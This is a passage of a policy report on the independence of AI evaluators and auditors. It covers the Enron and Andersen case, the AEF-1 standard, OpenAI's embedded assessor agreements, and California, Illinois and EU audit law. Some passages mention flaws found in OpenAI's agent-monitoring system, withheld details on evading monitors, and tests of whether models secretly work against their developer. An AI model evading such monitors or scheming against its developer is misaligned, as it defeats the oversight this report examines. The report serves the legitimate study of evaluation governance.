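Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001. Enron had hidden large debts in partnerships that Andersen allowed it to leave off its accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and about $27 million for other work. Andersen's staff destroyed documents as the investigation advanced, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm's clients had left.

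The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, bars auditors of public companies from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, financial system design, valuation, internal audit and several other services. Many of these services would require auditors to check their own work, and Tarnbrook has the same problem when it grades a model that its monitor protects. Auditors may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The Act also created a body to inspect and punish auditors.

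Congress left companies paying for their own audits. It also rejected a rule that would have made them change audit firms regularly, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of one. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit alone, which gave Andersen an incentive to keep Enron happy, and the Act does not remove that kind of incentive.

According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, the restrictions seem to be working so far. Their effect is hard to test because Congress changed several things at once and left no comparison group under the old rules.

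Research on auditors' income from non-audit services has produced mixed results. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied American companies in financial distress and found no significant link between how much auditors earned from these services and their willingness to warn that a company might not survive. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors more for such services were more likely to just meet or beat profit forecasts and made larger discretionary adjustments to their accounts. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) showed that much of that finding depended on how researchers measured the adjustments.

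The effect of consulting work on audits is hard to measure, partly because a company usually has only one auditor. Baghai and Becker could compare two credit rating agencies' opinions of the same company in the same year. Researchers who study auditors have to compare different companies, and companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ in other ways that affect their accounts.

### Why reputation may restrain a grader

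DeFond and colleagues suggested that auditors stayed honest because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from each of 100 clients, and would lose one client by giving an honest warning but 20 if it were caught giving a false all-clear. Leniency would then risk $20 million a year to keep $1 million, so it would pay only if the chance of exposure was below 5%.

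The chance of being caught is much higher when a company is close to failure, because bankruptcy may expose the auditor within months. Concern for reputation should therefore be most effective at keeping auditors honest when they decide whether to warn that a company may not survive. An auditor who is generous about a healthy company's profits runs less risk, which may partly explain why studies of different kinds of audit decisions disagree.

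The person in charge of a single client also has different incentives from the firm. Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was the largest client of the firm's Houston office, so partners there had much more to lose from angering Enron than the firm as a whole did.

Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large graders, but say, citing recent American history, that reputation isn't enough without oversight. They also mention evidence that some auditors in Gujarat could charge more because of their reputation for accuracy. So there was some demand for honest audits, but not enough to prevent widespread false reporting.

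### What carries over to AI scores

Reputation can restrain a grader only if people eventually find out which grades were wrong. Industries differ greatly in how often that happens.

| Grade | What can expose a bad one | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution audit | A second measurement | Days or weeks |
| Credit rating | Default | Often a year or more |
| Company audit | Bankruptcy or corrected accounts | Months or years |
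| ESG rating | Later news about the company | Years, and open to dispute |
| AI safety score | No agreed outcome | Unclear |

If Ostrey's model scores 82 and later helps someone break into a bank, Tarnbrook can reply that 82 never meant the model was harmless. Nobody agreed beforehand how many such incidents are consistent with a score of 82. The number of incidents would also depend on how many people used the model and for what, and Ostrey may have replaced the model before anyone counted them.

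Even if people agreed on which outcome to measure, there are too few AI models to repeat the Indian study. Tarnbrook ranks 20 models, while Baghai and Becker's default test used 18,707 observations, including 706 followed by a default. A simple comparison would need about 6,500 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 3.8% to 4.8%.

ESG ratings are therefore a better guide than credit ratings to how a conflict might affect AI scores. The ESG study also found a larger bias relative to the spread of the ratings, at 0.17 standard deviations, compared with about 0.08 for the 0.3-notch bias in Indian credit ratings. This fits the idea that graders are more lenient when errors are harder to expose, but the two studies differ too much in country, period and the type of tie between rater and rated company to establish it.

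All these studies concern graders who stood to gain from giving good grades, so they provide no estimate of how harshly Tarnbrook might grade a developer that buys nothing from it.

The Gujarat method is easier to apply to AI in one respect, because it doesn't need a later outcome. An outsider could rerun a random fifth of Tarnbrook's tests on the same version of each model and relabel the answers. As in Gujarat, the checks would have to be unannounced so that neither Tarnbrook nor the developer could prepare. Random assignment would be harder because few evaluators can test an advanced model properly, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. A new evaluator may also need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for this kind of work.

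Repeat checks would catch skipped tests and lenient labels, but not Tarnbrook choosing tests that suit a client, because an outsider who reran those tests would get the same flattering result. Gujarat's auditors couldn't choose what to test, since the regulator had already set which pollutants they had to measure and the limit for each.

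## Do evaluators' own independence rules work?

In Gujarat, a state regulator decided what auditors had to measure and helped test new rules for them, but AI evaluators have mostly written their own rules. Several now use AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Its first-listed author, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce and chair of the Forum, according to NPR. His co-authors include people from METR and from SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks.

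### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 sets conditions for one evaluation of one system, whose developer it calls the "system provider". It runs to about 19 pages, including a checklist that the evaluator fills in. These are its main conditions:

- The evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings. It has enough computing power to repeat and vary its tests, and enough time to finish them.
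- "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator."
- The developer may pay for the work, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- The evaluator discloses potential conflicts of interest that are relevant to the evaluation. Specific items cover shareholdings and whether anyone on the team "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.
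- The evaluator decides the scope and methods, and how to present the results.
- The report describes the methods, the access and the results in enough detail for readers to interpret them. The developer may have confidential information removed, but not findings it dislikes.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarises AEF-1's conditions on access and editorial freedom. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes its clauses on control and disclosure word for word in a critique. SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, explains how it applies the parts on payment and redaction. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no payment from others, and reports which it did each time. So AEF-1 evidently allows developers to pay for assessments of their own models.

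SecureBio also follows some practices that go beyond the standard. It keeps some test questions entirely private and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the others. It gives developers only summary results, which makes it harder to tune a model to particular questions. These practices would have addressed much of the criticism of FrontierMath.

### How Tarnbrook would do

Suppose Tarnbrook wants to advertise its assessment of Ostrey's model as meeting AEF-1. Ostrey supplies 25% of Tarnbrook's income through the monitor contract. Ostrey could hurt Tarnbrook by leaving but can't give its managers orders, so most people would probably call this influence rather than control. The contract also doesn't depend on the grade, at least on paper. Tarnbrook would have to disclose the contract and could then publish the assessment.

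The AI Evaluator Forum organised a much stricter letter nine months later. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, sets out what frontier developers (those building the most advanced models) should accept when they let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developers. The word "other" implies that a fee for the assessment itself is acceptable.

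| Tarnbrook's situation | AEF-1 | September 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrey pays more for a higher grade | Barred | Barred |
| Ostrey buys Tarnbrook | Barred | Barred |
| A rival of Ostrey's buys Tarnbrook | Disclose | Barred if the rival is a frontier developer |
| Ostrey pays a flat fee for the assessment | Disclose | Disclose and mitigate |
| Ostrey pays $3 million a year for the monitor | Disclose | Barred if "significant" |
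| Ostrey's customers buy Tarnbrook's filters | Disclose if relevant | Disclose and mitigate |
| A Tarnbrook analyst is discussing a job at Ostrey | Disclose if relevant | Disclose and mitigate |

The letter doesn't define "significant". If the Forum adopted the 10% limit from other fields that Brundage and colleagues mention, Tarnbrook would have to cut the monitor contract from $3 million to $1 million, assuming its other income stayed at $9 million. Neither document clearly covers the filters, because Ostrey's customers, rather than Ostrey, buy them.

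The letter also covers only evaluators who work inside a developer. The heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both signed it in a personal capacity, and Artificial Analysis sells private tests to developers that appear in its index. Neither company would break the letter's terms by publishing a ranking. But the letter's drafters considered side business with a developer serious enough to disqualify an embedded evaluator, and it's hard to see why the same business would be harmless for a firm that grades the developer from outside.

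Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic might fail the letter's test because the two companies have a joint business group, though that depends on how large the business is.

### What evaluators add to the standard

METR goes further than AEF-1 by refusing payment for its risk assessments. In its conflict policy, METR also tells staff to write a full account of every potential conflict on an assessment, then ask whether a "reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading that account. This is a test of independence in appearance, much like the one accountants use. It has no cut-off date and no list of relationships, so it can catch conflicts that nobody thought of when writing the policy. Its weakness is that METR's own staff decide what the reasonable outsider would think.

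Transluce has its own independence policy and also applied AEF-1 to a published evaluation of how models respond to users with mental health problems. The Forum's letter cites that evaluation, METR's 2026 risk report and SecureBio's practices as early uses of the standard, and says such conditions should increasingly be "standardized, codified, and enforced". Evaluators that claim to meet AEF-1 currently fill in the checklist themselves.

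### An evaluator in job talks with Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, which METR disclosed with the report. On the AEF-1 checklist, METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

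That answer was accurate, because a person discussing a job doesn't yet have it. But the prospect of a job can still be a large incentive to write a lenient report. Suppose a Tarnbrook analyst earns $150,000 and Ostrey is considering her for a post at $600,000. If an honest but harsh report would cut her chance of an offer from one in two to one in four, writing it would cost her an expected $112,500 in the first year alone. Tarnbrook may lose nothing, so the analyst, like Arthur Andersen's Houston partners, can have much more at stake than her firm.

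It isn't clear which finding would have pleased Anthropic. The company was preparing to go public, and investors may like fast progress, but its chief executive had just called for a slower pace. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" and that many of those conclusions matched his own.

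The redactions make one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic matter more. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Readers can't check the conclusions against that evidence, so they have to rely on the evaluators' judgment, and one of them might soon have been working for Anthropic.

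McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The Forum's letter would probably allow these redactions. It permits time-limited redactions to protect intellectual property and public safety, among other things, and an assessment of what speeds up AI research is likely to consist largely of such information.

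In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed a conclusion. METR also said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Readers can therefore see where they are relying on trust, but they still have nothing to check.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

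Bak-Coleman (late November 2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's twelve member organisations are too closely tied to the industry to count as independent. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had a name like "Cleaner Futures".

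People involved in the Forum replied to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1, but reading it did not reassure him. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, sets up an evaluation group with money from an investor's charity, and accepts a job offer from the company while assessing it. He says no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this.

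His most convincing criticism concerns recent employment. The checklist asks only about people who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses anyone who left last month. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives two examples besides the job talks:

- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its 2026 risk report, which covered OpenAI among others. The report's checklist doesn't mention his former job.
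- Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on persuasion risks and appears as a contributor in its report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote the mental health evaluation by Transluce, which tested GPT-4o.

Neither man hid his past. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) introduced Cunningham as "most recently a data scientist at OpenAI", and Hewitt lists the consulting on his website. But readers of the two evaluations shouldn't have to search for this, and the evaluations would have included it if the evaluators had been asked a question with a time limit. Hewitt's case also raises the self-review threat from the accountants' list, because he had helped with OpenAI's account of a model he later evaluated. His earlier work was on persuasion, though, and the evaluation was about mental health.

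Bak-Coleman is also right about competitors. The control clause covers only the system provider, so OpenAI could control a firm that assesses Anthropic without breaching it, though the firm would have to disclose any shares that OpenAI held. This looks like an oversight, because the employment question covers competitors. The September letter partly fixes it by ruling out embedded evaluators that any frontier AI company owns or governs. Bak-Coleman prefers the approach of two American heart associations, which treat a tie to a maker of a competing drug or device as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations affected by the tie.

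His objection about relatives is harder to judge. AEF-1 appears to treat shares that a spouse or dependant holds directly as a conflict, but its specific questions wouldn't cover a sister's shares, as in his example. A rule that covered every relative and friend would be difficult to follow, because people don't always know what their siblings own. Kalkar and colleagues limit theirs to immediate family.

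He also says AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard has no specific question about this, and it matters for METR, which has received support through a fund whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. It is hard to decide how far back to trace the money. A donor's holdings can change every day, and most large foundations probably own some technology shares through ordinary investment funds. A rule could reasonably require disclosure of direct stakes in the developer under test held by anyone who gives more than, say, 10% of the evaluator's budget.

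Even when the checklist questions miss a conflict, AEF-1's general clause requires evaluators to disclose any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. Job talks, a former employer and a donor's shares could all fall under it. METR reported the job talks even though the narrower question didn't require it to. Bak-Coleman's findings are therefore better described as gaps in the checklist than as permission to hide conflicts. But the general clause depends on evaluators being honest and recognizing their own conflicts, and checklists exist partly because people overlook them.

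Of his complaints, better disclosure would do least to solve evaluators' dependence on developers for future access. Almost every evaluator of unreleased models has this conflict, so disclosing it tells readers little. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* makes the related point that AEF-1 assesses a particular evaluation and assumes the evaluator already has access. Only developers, or a government with power over them, could promise access regardless of the findings. The September letter asks developers to protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, but not to guarantee them further work.

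Some of his other points are weaker. He contrasts AEF-1's 19 pages with medical journal editors' one-page conflict policy, but AEF-1 also covers access, methods and redaction. He makes a stronger point when he observes that almost all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, because people in medicine have had decades to find the gaps in conflict policies.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research tried out embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

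METR and Redwood found several serious weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed them, but the evaluators haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed.

There are good reasons to keep instructions for evading a monitor out of a public report. Escorts and company devices are also normal precautions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists both among the ways a developer might protect its secrets, but also warns that too much control over evaluators' notes and records can make an assessment less credible. The ban on disclosing redactions is harder to defend, because an evaluator can say that a passage is missing without revealing its contents. SecureBio tells readers whether redactions materially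 affect the conclusions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency next time.

The evaluators were apparently willing to criticise OpenAI, and OpenAI let them publish an unfavourable summary of its monitoring. So the restrictions didn't prevent an unfavourable result in this case, but they left the public little way to judge how unfavourable it was.

The outside review of the Hugging Face attack that summer had a different problem, a shortage of time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Because METR worked unpaid, it would do well on most questions about conflicts, but less well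 on AEF-1's requirement for sufficient time.

### OpenAI's November agreements

After Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September 2026 to do the same and to give them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge by AI companies.

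| Assessor | What it will examine | Time | Contact with staff | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, six people | Staff OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
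| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in 2027 | Researchers OpenAI approves in advance | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Unclear | Unclear | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities and study saved versions of the model, records of what it did, and monitoring logs. OpenAI admits that this is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR proposed in October. The two have also provisionally agreed on a wider test of OpenAI's monitors, but not yet on its scope.

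These terms are well short of what an employee can see. None of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff talk to each other, said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She added that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. (Mother Jones has a conflict of its own, which it discloses: its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

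OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to the tools and models most relevant to the claims they are checking. AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors.

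Narrow scope has some advantages. Six people who spend four months on four specific claims may learn more than three people who have six days to understand a whole incident. But OpenAI took part in choosing the claims, and even honest findings about them are of limited use if the public needed to know something else. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements as a first step but points out that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

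### What Apollo may publish

Apollo has explained its terms in the most detail. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The same principle applies to redactions. Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the July pilot.

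A separate rule covers conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that his team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo finds independent evidence, such as a gap in the logs. This protects OpenAI from rumours. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But if the engineer isn't on the approved list and contacts Apollo himself, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, which may deter employees from reporting something embarrassing.

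Apollo's interest in selling Watcher matters here too, because part of its job at OpenAI is to judge whether the company's safeguards would detect a model working against the company. The September letter doesn't clearly rule out this conflict, because Watcher's customers are the companies that use Codex, not OpenAI. The letter has the same gap for Tarnbrook's filters. A frank statement about Watcher in both of Apollo's reports would at least let readers take the conflict into account.

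### Goodfire's two connections

Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and sells a platform for doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Neither the investment announcement nor the assessment agreement shows whether Anthropic still owns its stake, how large the stake is or whether it gives Anthropic any control. If Anthropic still has shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them in an assessment of OpenAI, but Bak-Coleman is right that the control clause would not forbid the assessment. The letter's ban on ownership by frontier companies is probably not aimed at small minority stakes, although it has no explicit exception for them.

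According to thezvi, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An investor who hopes for another offer has a reason to keep OpenAI happy, whereas Anthropic might gain from a harsh report about a competitor. As in Tarnbrook's case, outsiders can't tell which interest is stronger, or whether either affects the researchers.

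The kind of work Goodfire does may matter more than the shares. Goodfire will use its platform to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help to improve alignment. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience. The work is useful, but closer to a technical service than to an assessment, as thezvi also observes. If Goodfire later reported that the training had produced a well-behaved model, it would partly be grading its own work. AEF-1's specific questions about control, shares and employment don't cover this conflict. Kalkar and colleagues' proposed ban on selling remediation to companies under evaluation would address it directly.

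### The employees who talked to evaluators

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. All three had worked closely with the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

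OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without knowing what information the three researchers shared and what the company's rules allowed. Even if the researchers broke a legitimate rule, their dismissal could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

Balesni also said that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. He wrote that nobody had a good answer. All three former employees regard the November agreements as a retreat from that promise.

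The September letter asks developers to allow "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff" and to protect evaluators from retaliation, but it doesn't ask them to protect the staff. An evaluator that refuses payment, discloses every shareholding and keeps full control of its report can still miss a problem if the engineer who knows about it is afraid of losing his job for speaking up.

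## What does the law require of those who score or audit AI models?

Following AEF-1 and the September letter is voluntary, but governments began to write their own rules in 2026. Illinois became the first US state to make developers hire an independent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California passed two laws about auditors. Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for them, and Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) has a state agency designate qualified auditors as independent verification organisations.

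The European Union already regulated developers through its AI Act. It has different rules for outside evaluators that developers hire, a scientific panel that advises the European Commission's AI Office, and experts whom the Commission appoints to test a model. The table also includes the White House Accord, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. A cooling-off period is the time someone must wait between working for a developer and judging it, in either order.

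| Rule | Who it covers | Who chooses and pays | Other services or ties barred | Cooling-off period | What is disclosed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | The client | Auditing one's own work; any tie likely to impair independence | 12 months for some former staff | Auditor's details to the public, report to the client | Removal from the register |
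| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | Auditors that want state designation | The client, at market rates | Control by the client; no list of services | None named | Yearly report, including funding changes | Loss of designation |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Large developers | The developer | Financial interest in the developer | Unclear | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
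| White House Accord | Six companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | The developer | Dependence on the developer | Scoring criteria in preparation | How the developer selects evaluators | Fines under the AI Act, for developers |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 advisers | The Commission | Jobs or contracts with AI providers | None for past jobs | Declarations of interest | Dismissal |
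| EU rules on appointed experts, March 2026 draft | Experts who test models for the Commission | The Commission | No automatic bar | Ties over the past 12 months count | No declaration required | Unclear |

### Which audits are compulsory?

The Illinois law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement.

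The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, according to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, which resells technology to governments. Suppose Ostrey promises in its framework to send each new model 1,000 harmful requests before release, but sets no minimum refusal rate. Ostrey would pass the audit whether the model refused 60% of the requests or 96%, provided it ran the tests. A clean audit will therefore be evidence that a developer kept its promises, but how much it indicates about safety will depend on what the developer promised.

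California has detailed rules for auditors, but frontier developers there don't have to hire one. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody needs an independent verification organisation to develop or operate an AI system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, which analyses an earlier version of that bill, presents the register as preparation in case the state requires audits later. Industry associations opposed that version too.

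AB 1405 will still affect voluntary audits. Early drafts covered only audits that a state statute required, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show. The final law covers any audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law, and from 2029 anyone who sells such an audit must be registered. "State law" presumably means California's, so an auditor who works only on the Illinois requirement probably won't have to register.

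California may go further. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers and whether it should define what counts as an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In Congress, the proposed Frontier Act would put testing requirements into federal law.

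For now, the White House Accord is the closest thing to a national policy. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press and Forbes reported when the companies signed it. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI, one of the signatories, linked its November agreements to the Accord, so it seems to think it can meet its commitments with assessors it chose and terms it negotiated.

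People who want honest evaluations disagree about how much legal requirements help. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong requirements can stop companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Both may be right about different developers. A law makes companies accept auditors they would otherwise have refused, but it may give a company that was already cooperating a reason to do only what the law requires.

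### Who pays, and what else may the auditor sell?

Neither state adopted Gujarat's practice of assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool. SB 813 lets a verification organisation charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates" if the payment doesn't depend on the result. Under AB 1405, reasonable pay for an audit isn't by itself a conflict of interest. In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor, who may have no financial interest beyond a fee that doesn't depend on the findings, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), which describes the bill as the legislature passed it.

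These rules prevent the most blatant bribes, but Ostrey could presumably still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her law doesn't solve this problem, because it restricts auditors but still lets developers choose among them.

AB 1405 is stricter about auditors' other business with their clients. A registered auditor may not evaluate anything that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the client. If Ostrey hired Tarnbrook to audit its safety controls, and those controls included Tarnbrook's monitor, the audit would be illegal. If Goodfire helped OpenAI improve a model's alignment, the rule would also bar Goodfire from later auditing that work for compliance with California law.

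Apollo didn't build its monitor, Watcher, for OpenAI, so the ban on auditing one's own work wouldn't prevent Apollo from auditing OpenAI's safeguards. But AB 1405 also bars an audit if the auditor has any financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. This test could cover a firm that sells a competing safeguard.

California's test might apply to Tarnbrook's filters, which AEF-1 and the September letter don't clearly cover. The test depends on whether the interest would affect the auditor's judgment, whoever the money comes from, so it could apply to an auditor who profits from a bad result. This is one reading of a law that hasn't taken effect, and it will remain uncertain until the agency or a court decides a case.

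One of the law's reporting requirements could benefit Tarnbrook. For each deficiency, the auditor must, where appropriate, describe measures that would reasonably address it. A firm that sells filters could conclude that Ostrey needs more filtering, and it might be right. The law doesn't specifically bar auditors from recommending measures they sell, although the general test may stop the worst cases.

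SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts and has no "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, but the bill does not list forbidden services. The agency has until January 2028 to develop the criteria, so it could still adopt the ban on selling remediation that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards. Those standards draw on decades of experience, including what the profession learned from Enron, but they were written mainly with financial statements in mind. The agency must also refer any complaint about an accountant in good standing to the state's accountancy board, whose staff may know little about AI.

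### Former employees and future employers

AB 1405 bars anyone working on a covered audit from seeking, negotiating for or accepting a job with the client during the audit. METR's study probably wouldn't have been a covered audit, because it measured how fast Anthropic improved its models rather than whether Anthropic complied with the law. If it had been covered, the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic would have been barred from taking part.

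The rule ends when the person stops working on the audit. A Tarnbrook analyst could finish on Friday and call Ostrey about a job on Monday. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have made auditors wait 12 months before accepting such a job, but the final version drops that requirement. The wait would have reduced the temptation to please a future employer, though it might have deterred specialists from becoming auditors.

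AB 1405 keeps a waiting period for people who move from a client to its auditor. An auditor may not assign someone to an audit if, during the previous 12 months, they worked for the client in a job with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit. This would fill part of the gap on recent employment that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1's checklist.

In March 2026 the European Commission published draft rules for the experts it may appoint to test models. The Commission would consider whether an expert and the developer had shared owners, managers, staff or resources, or had a contract, in the previous 12 months. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, objected on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce AI risks.

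Uuk points out that the European Medicines Agency bars people who have worked for a drug company in the previous three years from serving as committee members or experts. The agency also considers unpaid advisory roles. The European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare investments, research funding and other interests from the past five years. The draft rules for AI, by contrast, focus on formal contracts and could miss research grants, advisory board seats and arrangements for access to computing power. METR's free use of developers' models might be an example of such an access arrangement.

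The institute's counter-proposal would at first be more lenient than the draft. Until 2 August 2028, experts could come straight from a developer, whatever their past jobs, because few other people have the skills. Stricter limits would apply after that. In the next table, a former Ostrey employee whose job there involved safety testing wants to assess Ostrey's model.

| When she left Ostrey | AB 1405 | Commission's draft | Institute's proposal, until August 2028 | Institute's proposal, afterwards |
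|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months ago | Barred | Taken into account | Allowed | Barred |
| 20 months ago | Allowed | Not considered | Allowed | Taken into account |
| 40 months ago | Allowed | Not considered | Allowed | Allowed |

Throughout both periods, the institute would bar experts from taking a job with any developer of general-purpose models for 12 months after their appointment, much like the rule California dropped. It also wants experts to have no current ties to any such developer, even one that didn't make the model under test. This would address Bak-Coleman's complaint that evaluators' rules leave out competitors.

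The trade-off is reasonable in principle, since recent employees know the most about how a developer works. But the Commission will start using its powers during the period in which the institute would ignore past jobs, and early cases may set the pattern for later ones. Publishing experts' interests would reduce this risk with little added burden. Uuk says the draft doesn't require experts to declare conflicts, even though the Commission already requires this of its scientific panel.

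The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. During their two-year term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that outsiders might reasonably see as a problem, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and the Commission publishes these declarations. Members who break the rules can lose their post.

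### What the public sees, and who gets punished

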